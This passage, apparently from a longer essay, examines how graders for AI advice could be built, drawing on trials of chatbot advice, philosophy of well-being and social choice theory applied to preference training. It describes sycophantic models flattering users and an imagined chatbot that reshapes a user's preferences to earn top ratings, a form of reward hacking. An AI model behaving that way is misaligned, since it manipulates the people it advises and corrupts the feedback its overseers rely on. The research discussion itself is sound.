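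A laboratory could reduce the role of luck by following thousands of people and comparing them with others who got different advice. A few research teams have tried this on a smaller scale.

### A trial of advice on health, careers and relationships

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the larger trials, run by researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute. They recruited 2,302 adults broadly representative of the British population. Each participant chose to discuss health, careers or relationships and answered 16 questions about that topic. The researchers then randomly assigned participants to one of nine versions of a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o, one of the most widely used models at the time.

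Eight of the versions gave personal advice, covering every combination of three settings: extra or minimal safety instructions, specific actions or general guidance, and access or no access to the participant's personal details. In the ninth, participants talked about their hobbies instead.

Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the people in the advice groups said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of those who had talked about hobbies, whose conversations also contained suggestions. Of the three settings, only access to personal details made a clear difference, raising the figure from 73.6% to 77.7%. People followed career advice least often, with 64.8% saying they had done so. They followed advice with serious consequences about as readily as trivial advice.

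The researchers combined ten questionnaires into one well-being score. Right after the conversation, the advice groups scored 0.09 lower than the hobby group. By the follow-up, the difference was −0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.04. Such scores normally have a standard deviation of about 1, so the first difference was small and the second was close to zero. The average doesn't seem to hide harm to a minority, since similar shares of every group moved into the clinical range for depression or anxiety.

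People who followed the advice felt better afterwards than people who didn't, but the same was true in the hobby group. Perhaps acting on any suggestion is good for people, or perhaps those who were ready to make a change would have improved anyway. A grader that rewarded a model whenever users followed its advice could not tell these explanations apart, and would mainly train the model to be persuasive.

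The trial has limits that matter for Nina. Everyone talked to a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether the advice was better than no conversation. Participants also self-reported whether they had followed the advice. Three weeks is long enough to find out whether better sleep habits help, but by then Nina would barely have started her job.

A safety filter also replaced any answer that looked harmful, and building it showed how hard it is to get a standard for advice from experts. Luettgau and colleagues hired clinicians, occupational coaches and relationship counsellors to rate about 6,700 pieces of advice from 0 (safe) to 4 (severely harmful). The experts agreed poorly, with kappas between 0.11 and 0.35. The team excluded the least consistent raters and the most disputed examples, and trained a small model on the rest. The model separated clearly safe advice from clearly harmful advice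 96% of the time, but picked the exact level of harm only 70% of the time. So a grader can probably learn to catch dangerous advice. But few people would call either of Nina's options dangerous, and experts who barely agree about harm may agree even less about which option is better for her.

### Why good answers don't always help

Researchers can see more easily where medical advice goes wrong, because they can check it against agreed answers. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Andrew Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 British adults descriptions of medical problems whose answers doctors had agreed on. Some participants consulted GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and the rest used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

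When the researchers gave them the full descriptions, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. The people who consulted the models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and they did no better than the comparison group at this or at deciding how urgently to seek care. Many left out important symptoms, and when a model suggested several conditions, they often picked the wrong one. These models were from 2024, and later ones may ask better questions. Still, a grader given only the models' answers to the full descriptions would have overestimated how much the models helped people.

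*The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance* describes a trial that measured money instead. In a five-month experiment with 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs, Otis, Clarke and colleagues gave a randomly chosen group a business assistant built on GPT-4. They detected no average effect on revenues or profits. But the entrepreneurs who had been doing badly before the trial did nearly 10% worse with the assistant, while those who had been doing well may have gained more than 15%.

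If the two groups were equally large, the average gain would be:

(15% − 10%) / 2 = 2.5%

An effect that small would be hard to detect because small businesses' income is erratic. Estimates for subgroups are less certain than averages, and the gain for the stronger group is the more doubtful of the two.

The difference seems to come from which suggestions the entrepreneurs chose to carry out, not from the questions they asked or the answers they got. If that is right, the same text can be good advice for one person and bad advice for another, and a grader couldn't tell which just by reading it carefully. "You can still play in the evenings" might work for a disciplined graduate but not for one who will come home exhausted, so the grader would have to predict what Nina will do with the advice.

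### Why the user's rating is a poor answer key

Asking Nina to rate the advice seems to avoid this problem. She knows more about herself than any grader does, and her rating takes only a click to collect.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. It began withdrawing the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check.

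In tests before the release, a small group of users seemed to like the new version, while some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI sided with the users and later called this the wrong decision. Clicks can still be useful feedback, since a thumbs-down usually means that something has gone wrong, as the company points out. It also suspected other causes, including the model's memory of past conversations. But users' approval had been part of both the training reward and the test, so the test was unlikely to expose a model that had learned to win approval in the wrong way.

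In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured what flattering advice does to people. They first gave 11 models posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. In 2,000 cases where the forum had decided that the poster was in the wrong, the models told the poster they weren't at fault 51% of the time on average.

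The team then had 800 people discuss a conflict from their own lives with one of two versions of a chatbot. One version affirmed the user's actions about as often as commercial models do, and the other didn't. On a seven-point scale, people who talked to the affirming version rated themselves about one point more in the right and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. A study with 804 people who read about invented conflicts found larger effects on their judgment and the same 9% difference in rated quality. The version of the paper published in Science, by Cheng and colleagues, adds a third experiment, for a total of 2,405 participants.

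In the invented conflicts, most people thought the user was in the wrong, so it's fair to say the affirming answers misled readers. The real conflicts are harder to assess because the chatbot had only the user's side, and some of those users may have been right not to apologise. The experiments also measured only what people intended to do. Even so, if two versions of a chatbot push people in opposite directions and people reliably prefer the one that agrees with them, their preference is weak evidence about which advice was better.

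Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, object that Reddit is unusually argumentative, which would make any chatbot look agreeable by comparison. They ran a fairer test with a newer model, ChatGPT-5.5. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some discussed the decision with the model, some with another participant, and some with nobody. The model still affirmed what the user was doing more often than the human advisers did, in 87% of conversations compared with 47%.

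Participants rated the model as far more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers. But they planned to give £25.80 on average after talking to the model, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice, and these differences could easily be due to chance. So people can admire advice that has little or no effect on what they do. The ratings don't show that people prefer a chatbot to a good human adviser, because the human advisers were strangers who wrote about an eighth as much.

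When Maier and colleagues asked the model the same question directly, it gave the whole £97 to charity all 20 times. When it suggested an amount in conversation, the average was £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. The model apparently adjusted its advice to the person it was talking to. That might be tact or flattery, and because there is no answer key for how much to donate, we can't tell which from the transcripts alone. A laboratory that tested the model only on isolated questions would have thought its advice was quite different from what it told people in conversation.

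Ratings also reflect things that have little to do with the advice. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people discussed relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days. How competent and useful they found it depended more on repeated use than on whether it had personal information about them. In a month-long trial described in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), a chatbot that sought a relationship with users put them in a slightly better mood than one that avoided relationships, but it had no detectable effect on their emotional or social health.

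Career advice can go wrong in ways other than flattery. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (Nepal, Soh and colleagues, 2026) examines a trial in which young adults spent four days thinking about their careers, either by talking to a GPT-4o chatbot or by answering nearly the same questions in writing. In the larger of its two studies, which 224 people finished, chatbot users ended slightly less committed to their plans and slightly more doubtful. The chatbot praised participants in half of its turns despite instructions not to flatter, but the praise had no detectable link to the outcomes. The people it most often pressed to make a decision ended with the most doubts, though it may have pressed them more because they were already hesitant.

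The programme was meant to help people commit to a career, so by that measure the chatbot did worse. But if Nina is about to choose law only to please her parents, a little doubt might be the best outcome of the conversation. The chatbot users also became more flexible about their careers, and whether that is a benefit depends on what makes a life go well.

### Three theories of what makes a life go well

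Suppose we could see both of Nina's possible lives, although no real grader can. As a lawyer, she enjoys most days and has time for her friends. As a pianist, she worries about the rent and spends half the year travelling, but she makes an album that other musicians admire. Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) distinguishes three kinds of theory we could use to judge which life is better for her.

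Hedonism holds that a life is good to the extent that it contains more pleasure than suffering. On this view, the chatbot was right if the lawyer's days are more pleasant. The theory suits a grader best because an app could ask Nina how she feels several times a day and average the answers. But suppose the pianist's album failed and her chatbot told her every morning that critics loved it. She would feel wonderful, and a hedonist would have to call this excellent for her as long as she never found out.

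Robert Nozick made a similar objection in 1974 with an imaginary machine that gives people any experiences they like. He thought most of us would refuse to plug in because we want to do things, not just feel as if we were doing them. Hedonists reply that people may just dislike giving up the life they know. When Felipe De Brigard asked people in 2010 to imagine they were already in such a machine, about half chose to stay. That weakens Nozick's evidence, though the half who would leave still seem to want something besides pleasant experience.

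According to desire theories, Nina's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants. The false praise doesn't make her life go better, because she wanted real critics to like a real album. The advice to study law looks bad when she is 22 and wants to make music more than anything, but good when she is a lawyer of 32 who wants the life she has. Desire theorists therefore have to say which desires count, and many choose the ones Nina would have if she were well informed.

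In objective list theories, some things, often including knowledge, friendship and achievement, are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. The pianist achieves more and the lawyer has more time for her friends, so comparing their lives depends on how much each item matters, and some philosophers doubt that the items can always be ranked. Such a list resembles a rubric for lives, and it is just as hard to decide how much weight each item should get.

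Peter Railton also objected that it would be strange to call something good for a person if she could never care about it, even when thinking clearly. If Nina would feel nothing about her album, it is hard to see how it makes her life better, however much it does for jazz. Some list theorists accept this and count achievements only if the person values them.

A grader can therefore be right about Nina's moods, wishes and achievements and still not know whether the chatbot gave her good advice. But the theories agree about many other cases. Advice that left her poor, friendless and miserable in a job she never wanted would be bad under all three, and a grader can learn to recognise that without settling which theory is right.

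### Choosing a life she hasn't tried

The philosopher L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that Nina may be unable to make this choice rationally in the usual way. Applied to her case, the argument runs:

1. To choose rationally between law and music, Nina has to compare how valuable each life would be for her.
2. That value depends on what it would be like for her to live it.
3. She can't know what it would be like until she has lived it.
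4. So she can't compare the two lives, and can't choose between them rationally in this way.

Premise 1 is the ordinary theory of rational choice, in which people weigh the value of each outcome by its probability. Paul supports premise 2 by pointing out that people normally make such decisions by imagining how each life would feel to them. Premise 3 relies on a comparison with simpler experiences, such as the taste of durian, which no description can convey to someone who has never eaten one. Becoming a parent, Paul's main example, is much more complicated and also changes what the person cares about.

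Premise 2 is open to doubt. Nina might want to be a musician because she thinks music is worth making, even if the life turns out unpleasant. In that case she can compare the options without knowing how either would feel. Paul can answer that nearly everyone cares at least a little about how their life will feel, and the problem remains for them.

Premise 3 also seems too strong for Nina. She has played in bars and could spend a summer in a law office, and she can learn something from both. But a summer in an office may be a poor guide to ten years of practicing law, especially if the work changes her.

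Other critics accept the first three premises but deny that the conclusion follows, because Nina can learn how valuable an experience is without knowing what it is like. In 2009 Daniel Gilbert and colleagues asked women to predict how much they would enjoy a short date with a man. They predicted more accurately from one other woman's rating of the same man than from his photograph and profile, though most thought that the profile would be more useful. In the same way, Nina could ask a hundred former music students. If 60% of people like her would rate the life 9 out of 10 and the rest would rate it 3, its expected value is:

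0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 3 = 6.6

Richard Pettigrew defends this sort of calculation, which treats Nina's uncertainty about her future values like any other uncertainty. Paul objects that the figures describe other people, and that someone who lets a statistic override her own sense of what matters is no longer choosing as herself. Paul suggests that Nina could instead decide whether she wants to discover what a musician's life is like, whatever it turns out to be.

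The appeal to other people's experience seems the stronger side of this argument for a grader, which needs only to predict accurately, not to live authentically. It could also learn from far more lives than Nina could ask about. If Paul is right, Nina's judgment is least reliable on the day she asks, which is when she clicks the button. But the figures would come from people who chose music and had already been changed by it, and who may have been more talented or had richer parents than Nina.

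### The fully informed adviser

Railton proposed a standard for a person's good that uses their own desires but corrects for their ignorance. In *Moral Realism* (1986), he describes Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and longs for milk, not knowing that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. Railton imagines Lonnie-Plus, who has all of Lonnie's tastes and circumstances but also complete knowledge and a perfect imagination. Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to drink clear fluids, so on Railton's theory clear fluids are good for Lonnie.

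Success is what the informed version of a person would want for the uninformed one, not what the informed version would want for itself. Nina-Plus, the informed version of Nina, already knows how both careers turn out, so she doesn't need a trial month at the law firm, but she might still want the real Nina to do one.

This would be an attractive ground truth for a grader. It lets the user be wrong, as Nina may be when she clicks thumbs-down, without imposing somebody else's idea of a good life. For simple questions like Lonnie's, a doctor can work out roughly what the adviser would say.

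Nina's question is harder because Nina-Plus has to know what both lives are like from the inside. David Sobel and Connie Rosati argued in the 1990s that no single person could have this knowledge. Someone who has spent ten years arguing cases may no longer hear music as the pianist does, and someone with the pianist's knowledge may not be able to enjoy a well-drafted contract as a lawyer would. Nina-Plus could live one life, forget it and then live the other, but she would then have to compare memories she can't hold in mind together. The order in which she recovered them might affect her verdict.

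Rosati also asks why Nina should care what Nina-Plus wants. Nina-Plus would have had so many experiences that her personality might be very different from Nina's. She might find Nina's ambitions childish, much as adults find it hard to take a teenager's heartbreak seriously. Railton can reply that the adviser's job is to want what is best for Nina as she is. But an adviser who no longer shares Nina's concerns may have to guess how much weight to give them.

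These objections may not matter much in easier cases. If Nina had overlooked a scholarship that would pay for the music course, almost any informed version of her would want her to know about it. The theory is weakest when two informed versions of her, shaped by different lives, would disagree.

### When advice changes what a person wants

The lawyer who is glad at 32 may have learned that law suited her, or she may have stopped wanting to play because it was too painful to keep wanting it. Jon Elster, in *Sour Grapes* (1983), calls the second kind of change an adaptive preference and illustrates it with the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. The change happens without the fox noticing and leaves him with a false opinion of the grapes. Elster doesn't object to people who deliberately learn to live within their limits.

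Amartya Sen gives a more serious example. In 1944, a year after the Bengal famine, researchers surveyed people near Calcutta about their health. Nearly half of the widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, but only 2.5% of the widows did. Sen argues that the widows were no healthier, but had learned to expect so little that they didn't complain. A grader that relied on such reports would rate the widows as needing less help, and would reward advice that taught people to expect less.

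Elster suggests a partial test. Someone who has learned from experience which life she prefers should still prefer it if the other becomes available again, while the fox would want the grapes as soon as he could reach them. A researcher could offer Nina, at 32, a funded place at the music college. If she then wanted it, her contentment would look like sour grapes. If she declined, she might really prefer law, or ten years might have changed her too much for the offer to tempt her.

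But if graders treat a satisfied person's verdict as adaptive whenever they disapprove of her life, no one can prove them wrong. Serene Khader, who has written about adaptive preferences and poor women, argues that people with this suspicion should talk with the person rather than overrule her. A chatbot can have that conversation, but the grader still has to decide how to interpret her answers.

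Even if Nina's later preferences are perfectly healthy, they conflict with her earlier ones. Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) proposes treating her past, present and future selves rather like members of a group, and averaging the values they give to each option. Suppose the 22-year-old rates a life in law at 4 and a life in music at 8. If she chooses law, she will rate it 10 at the age of 32, and if she chooses music, she will rate it 6, mostly because of the rent. With equal weights, the two options tie:

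law: (4 + 10) / 2 = 7

music: (8 + 6) / 2 = 7

Law wins by 8.2 to 6.6 if the later self gets 70% of the weight, but music wins by 7.4 to 5.8 if the present self does. The calculation also assumes that the lawyer's 10 and the pianist's 6 are on the same scale, though the two women might mean quite different things by their numbers. Pettigrew allows people to choose different weights, and thinks it can be reasonable to give more weight to selves who have more in common with the present one. That would favour music, because the lawyer cares about very little of what Nina cares about now.

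A grader for advice needs weights like these, and a laboratory could set them without noticing. It would give all the weight to the present self by counting clicks on the day, or to the future self by surveying users ten years later. The survey would reward a chatbot for making Nina easy to satisfy, even though it seems the better measure because she knows more by then. Suppose she kept using the chatbot after she joined the firm, and it told her every evening that she had never had much talent and that serious people outgrow music. By 32 she might be entirely content and give the advice full marks, which the chatbot would have earned by changing her preferences, a form of reward hacking.

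One remedy is to ignore any change in what Nina wants if the chatbot caused it by means she would have objected to beforehand. That rules out the nightly discouragement, which she would have hated at 22. But at 22 she might also have hated the thought of becoming someone who seldom plays, even if the change came from ten years of interesting cases and not from manipulation. Now a lawyer, she remembers feeling that way and thinks she was being a snob about lawyers.

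## One score for many people and many values

Nina at 22 and Nina at 32 disagree about law, and a grader has to decide how much each of them counts. A town or a novel's readership poses the same problem with more people. A reward is a single number, so for any two answers, either one scores higher or they tie. If the wall scores higher than the marsh and the marsh scores higher than the road, the wall must also score higher than the road. A group's preferences don't have to follow these rules, and one person's values may not either.

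### When majorities go round in a circle

Suppose the coastal town is considering three plans: build the sea wall, restore the salt marsh that used to absorb storms, or move the lowest streets inland. The residents fall into three equal groups.

| Group | Favourite | Second | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopkeepers | wall | marsh | move |
| Anglers | marsh | move | wall |
| Taxpayers inland | move | wall | marsh |

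Two-thirds of the town prefer the wall to the marsh, two-thirds prefer the marsh to moving, and two-thirds would rather move than have the wall. The majority's preferences form a cycle even though each resident's preferences are consistent. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785.

A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these votes has to give each plan a score. At the best fit, the number of wins the model predicts for each plan equals the number it actually got. Each plan wins two-thirds of its comparisons with one rival and one-third with the other:

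2/3 + 1/3 = 1

Equal scores predict that each plan wins half its comparisons with each rival, and 1/2 + 1/2 is also 1. So the best fit gives all three plans the same score, and unequal scores fit worse.

A tie may fairly summarize a deadlock, but the plans would also tie if every resident thought them equally good. The model predicts an even split on every pair, when the real split is two to one. The tie also depends on annotators having compared every pair equally often. If nobody had compared moving with the wall, the best fit would put the wall 0.69 above the marsh and the marsh 0.69 above moving. It would then predict that 80% of residents prefer the wall to moving, when two-thirds prefer moving.

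A grader that compares answers in pairs, like the critic in *Writing-Zero*, may not produce a ranking. It could favour the sea wall over the marsh, the marsh over moving, and moving over the wall. Voting theorists have a rule for such cases called maximal lotteries, which Peter Fishburn studied in the 1980s. It picks an option at random, with probabilities set so that no rival would beat the lottery on average. Here each plan gets a one-in-three chance. This would work well for stories, since readers would get some variety, but few towns would want to choose a sea wall at random.

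### What Arrow's theorem rules out

Cycles might only show that majority voting is a poor rule. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the trouble is much more general. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives the version that is now standard. It concerns procedures that take each person's ranking of some options and produce one collective ranking, and it sets five conditions:

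1. Unrestricted domain: the procedure works whatever rankings people turn out to have.
2. Social ordering: the result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
3. Weak Pareto: if everyone prefers one option to another, so does the collective ranking.
4. Non-dictatorship: there is no person whose preferences the collective ranking always follows.
5. Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the collective order of two options depends only on how people rank those two against each other.

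If there are more than two options, no procedure meets all five conditions. Majority voting fails the second.

*AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) applies Arrow's theorem to training on human feedback and concludes that any voting rule that meets the theorem's other conditions must let one person make every decision. That is correct, but a laboratory can give up one of those conditions instead. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) points out that Arrow's result started a huge literature on what becomes possible when a condition is weakened.

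Arrow's theorem applies to a grader that learns only from rankings or pairwise choices and must handle any pattern of disagreement and rank three or more answers. A grader trained on pooled comparisons nearly fits this description. A flexible Bradley–Terry model always yields a ranking, respects unanimous preferences and has no dictator, so it must violate the theorem's independence condition.

The two lighthouse stories can show how. Say 60% of readers prefer "The Log" to "The Visit". A grader trained on that comparison scores "The Log" higher. Now add a slightly clumsier copy of "The Visit", which every reader ranks just below the original. Each story's average share of wins becomes:

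"The Log": (0.6 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.6

"The Visit": (0.4 + 1.0) / 2 = 0.7

The fitted model now scores "The Visit" higher and predicts that it would beat "The Log" about 58% of the time, although no reader has changed their mind about either story. Real training data may well contain many near-copies, since one model often writes several answers to the same prompt.

Less flexible graders can do worse. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) studies graders that score an answer by a weighted sum of fixed features. According to *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026), the best-fitting grader of this kind can violate even the Pareto condition, so it may rank an answer below one that everybody liked less.

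The theorem does not apply if preferences follow a certain pattern. Suppose the town has agreed to build a wall and is arguing about its height. Each resident has a favourite height and likes other heights less the further they are from it. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority voting among an odd number of such voters never cycles, and that the median voter's favourite wins. Preferences about how long or how formal an answer should be may follow a similar pattern. Novels differ in too many ways to be arranged along a single scale like this.

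Arrow's theorem also doesn't apply if people supply more than a ranking. If residents could say how much each plan mattered to them, on a scale that meant the same for everyone, a grader could add up the numbers and never get a cycle. Amartya Sen showed that knowing the strength of each person's preferences isn't enough without such a common scale, and Arrow thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's. A more modest alternative is to have everyone mark the plans "good", "acceptable" or "terrible". The plan with the best median grade can then win without breaking any of Arrow's conditions, restated for grades. But people have to mean the same thing by "acceptable". If their thresholds can differ widely, a closely related theorem applies. The annotators of WritingPreferenceBench shared a definition for a score of 3, good enough to publish, but they may have had different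 publishers in mind.

Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, warn that elections and preference training differ in ways that affect how the classic theorems of social choice apply. Voters in an election usually choose among the same few candidates, whereas an annotator sees only a handful of pairs, and the grader then has to score answers that nobody has compared. Those scores can be wrong even if the voting rule behind them is excellent.

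### Pooling as a hidden voting rule

The average share of wins in the lighthouse example is a version of a voting rule called the Borda count. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that a Bradley–Terry model trained on pooled comparisons ranks answers by this average. The proof assumes unlimited data, an even spread of pairs and a model flexible enough to give each answer any score. It covers every case of hidden context, the paper's term for anything that affects people's choices but that the model can't see, such as who made each choice.

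The paper's example is a chatbot that advises American students on college admissions. Pell Grants help students from poorer families pay for college, and most of the chatbot's users are too rich to qualify. The proportions below follow the paper, but the welfare figures are invented.

| Answer | 80% of students, richer | 20% of students, poorer | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains Pell Grants | 5 | 10 | 6.0 |
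| Covers something else | 6 | 2 | 5.2 |

Explaining the grants does more good on average, but 80% of students prefer the other answer. The grader therefore scores the other answer higher, and training makes the explanation less common. The Borda count is equivalent to a majority vote when there are two answers, but with more it can rank them differently from average welfare, even if the majority favours the better answer in every pair.

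Better training on the same comparisons can't always fix this. Suppose the explanation were worth only 3 to the poorer students. They would still prefer it to the alternative, so every comparison would stay the same. But its average would drop to 4.6, below 5.2, and it would be right to leave it out. A method that uses only the comparisons must give the same ranking in both cases, so it will be wrong in one of them.

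Pooling works much better if people's judgments differ only through random error. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that if the errors are equally large for every answer, and not too oddly distributed, the pooled ranking matches average welfare. So a laboratory should worry less about annotators who occasionally misread a story than about always outvoting the same kind of person.

Someone might still prefer the Borda count because it limits the influence of fanatics. It gives extreme preferences less weight than an average would, though here that hurts the poorer students. Average welfare is also a contestable standard, as the dispute over distributional weights showed.

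The Borda count is also easy to manipulate. A reader who wants "The Log" to win can rank its strongest rival lower than she thinks it deserves. Borda is said to have answered that his method was for honest people. Medieval advocates of the same rule recommended that voters first take an oath and rid themselves of sin, but a company that trains on its users' clicks can't ask this of them.

Siththaranjan and colleagues found the effects of hidden context in a public dataset. Annotators had picked the more helpful answer in about half of its pairs and the less harmful answer in the rest. When tested on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, a reward model trained on both halves preferred the harmful answer 25.1% of the time, compared with 3.7% for one trained only on the harmlessness half. The team then trained reward models that return a range of possible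 scores for each answer instead of one. Judging each answer by the bottom of its range reduced the rate to 13.4% in the best version, but lowered accuracy on helpfulness by two percentage points. A wide range can show that annotators disagreed, but not which of them were right.

### Two careers and a small raise

The same puzzle can arise when one person judges by several standards. A reader who ranks three stories by plot, prose and character may find that each story beats another on two of the three. Kenneth May used such cases in 1954 to explain why people's preferences are sometimes circular. Susan Hurley objected to applying Arrow's theorem to moral values because a value's ranking of the options is fixed, while a voter's can change, so there is no reason to require a procedure that can handle every possible ranking.

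Joseph Raz offered a more direct reason to doubt that one person's values always yield a ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* discusses his example, a choice between successful careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. Nina's choice is close enough. The argument, which the philosopher Ruth Chang named the small-improvement argument, runs:

1. For Nina, a career in law is neither better nor worse than one in music.
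2. A career in law with $500 a year more is better than the same career without it.
3. The career in law with the raise is still not better than music.
4. So law and music aren't equally good either.

If law and music were equally good, anything better than law would have to be better than music. No set of scores fits all three premises. Unequal scores for law and music break premise 1. If both score 7, the raise lifts law above music, to perhaps 7.01, which breaks premise 3.

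The simplest objection to Raz's argument is that Nina just doesn't know which career is better. Someone who was very unsure wouldn't be swayed by $500 either, so her hesitation alone doesn't show that there is no answer. If so, a single score is the right kind of target, and the grader needs better evidence. Raz's defenders reply that people often remain unsure even after learning a good deal about both lives, though no one knows everything about them.

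If premise 1 is true and not just a report of ignorance, philosophers give three main accounts of how the careers are related. On one, they are incomparable, so nothing positive can be said about how they rank overall. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) explains that economists can represent this with a set of scoring functions instead of one. One option is better than another only if it scores higher on every function in the set. A function weighted towards security might give law 8, law with the raise 8.1 and music 5, while one weighted towards art gives them 4, 4.1 and 9. Law scores higher with the raise than without it on both functions, but music scores lower than law on the first and higher on the second, with or without the raise.

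A grader built this way would not score either career above the other. It could still penalise advice to take the lower of two salaries for the same job. Whether it should accept both careers depends on what justifies a choice. Some theorists say the chosen option must be at least as good as every alternative, and neither career meets that standard. Others say only that no alternative can be better, which would allow the chatbot to recommend either career.

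Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, argues that the careers can be compared because there is a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal, which she calls being on a par. To compare the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo, she imagines a line of sculptors that starts with Michelangelo, each slightly less creative than the one before, and ends with someone plainly less creative than Mozart. Mozart can be compared with the last sculptor, and Chang thinks one small step can't turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one. Applying this to each step back up the line, she concludes that Mozart is comparable with Michelangelo, even though neither is more creative and they aren't equal.

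Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that this argument resembles the puzzle about a heap of sand. Removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else, yet a single grain isn't a heap. If "comparable" is vague in the same way, a long series of small steps proves nothing. Chang denies that "comparable" is vague.

If Chang is right, a scalar reward distorts the comparison, and adding error bars wouldn't help. She argues in *Parity, interval value, and choice* that giving each option an interval of values can't represent parity. In an interview with Cherwell, *Ruth Chang* (2026), she says that AI systems should learn to recognise hard choices and hand them back to people, who can then commit themselves to one option. On her theory, committing to law gives Nina a reason for it that she didn't have before. Nina's satisfaction at 32 would then partly reflect a reason she created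 by choosing, which the chatbot could not have known about when it advised her.

John Broome and others think vagueness explains all of these hard comparisons. Some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not, and counting their hairs doesn't settle it. Similarly, law may be better than music, worse or equally good, with nothing to determine which. Critics have offered many counterexamples to a principle that Broome's main argument relies on, but his view is simpler than Chang's because everyone already accepts that words are vague.

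Hard comparisons cause the least trouble for a scalar reward if they are merely vague. Any precise score is then one acceptable way to settle the comparison, much as a barber might define baldness by a number of hairs. But if the resulting scores are 7.01 and 7.00, group normalisation turns a hundredth of a point into a full-sized training update, and the chatbot may end up sending everyone like Nina to law school. One adviser who leans towards law does little harm, but a model that gives the same advice to a million graduates could leave a country short of musicians.

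The usual data would hide all this. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) objects that annotators generally have to pick one of two answers and can't call them incomparable. In a 2022 experiment cited in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, people who were allowed to defer a choice chose more consistently than people who had to decide. A "can't say" button wouldn't be enough to identify incomparable answers, because an annotator comparing two stories might press it when she is tired or when the stories are equally good. The small-improvement argument suggests fixing one weak sentence in one of the stories and asking her again. If the stories were equally good, she should now prefer the improved one, so a second "can't say" would rule out equality as the reason.

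### How a grader could avoid the problem

An engineer can reply that training doesn't require most of these comparisons, because it compares only answers to the same prompt. Chang's work supports this reply, since she holds that a comparison makes sense only with respect to something, such as creativity, and a prompt usually specifies what that is. This is a strong reply to the claim that a universal grader must rank everything against everything.

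Comparing only answers to the same prompt still leaves hard comparisons. The answers to Nina's question include both law and music, and a request for a story may produce a farce and a tragedy. Comparisons between domains also return in a weaker form, because one model learns from all the prompts. When training for creativity made Rubicon worse at following instructions, its developers had to decide how much of each they wanted. A laboratory that fills two-thirds of its training with policy questions and one-third with fiction makes a similar decision, even though no grader compares the two.

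Graders can also return several scores, or none. A grader of policies could report lives saved, cost and fairness separately, and a training program could reward an answer only if it does at least as well as its rival on every score. That respects incomparability, but it leaves less to learn from. If the scores are independent and ties are rare, the chance that one of two answers wins on all m of them is:

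2 × (1/2)^m

If scores are independent, the chance that one of two works beats the other on every score is 50% with two scores, about 6% with five and 0.2% with ten. Real qualities are often correlated, so the true figures would be higher, but a long list of separate scores would still leave many pairs unranked.

Another approach trains models on different weightings of the scores and lets the user choose between them. Under certain mathematical conditions, trying every set of weights finds every efficient compromise, meaning one where no score can rise without another falling. Nina could then move a slider between security and art. She would choose the weights instead of the laboratory, which seems right for a career, though she may find them as hard to choose as the original question was to answer.

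This leads to graders tied to a person or a stated community. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three aims for a model that serves people with different values. An Overton-pluralistic model presents the whole range of reasonable answers, so it would describe all three flood plans. A steerable model answers from the perspective the user specifies, such as the anglers'. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as the population does, so in this town it would recommend each plan about a third of the time. The paper reports evidence that standard training may reduce distributional pluralism.

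A steerable grader answers much of the objection from Arrow. If it grades stories for Olivia by Olivia's taste, she is a dictator in Arrow's sense, but no one has reason to object. However, it is hard to tell whether a model has adopted a perspective. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) compares how models decide with how organisations say they decide. In one of its domains, models that followed the stated process to very different degrees had similar accuracy. Two models could both recommend the marsh, one because it protects fish and the other because it is cheap. If a concrete alternative became cheaper, only the first would still recommend the marsh.

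Personal graders also bring back flattery. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) argues that a model can represent many views across a population and still end up agreeing with whichever user it is talking to. A grader that has learned Nina's taste from her clicks could make this worse.

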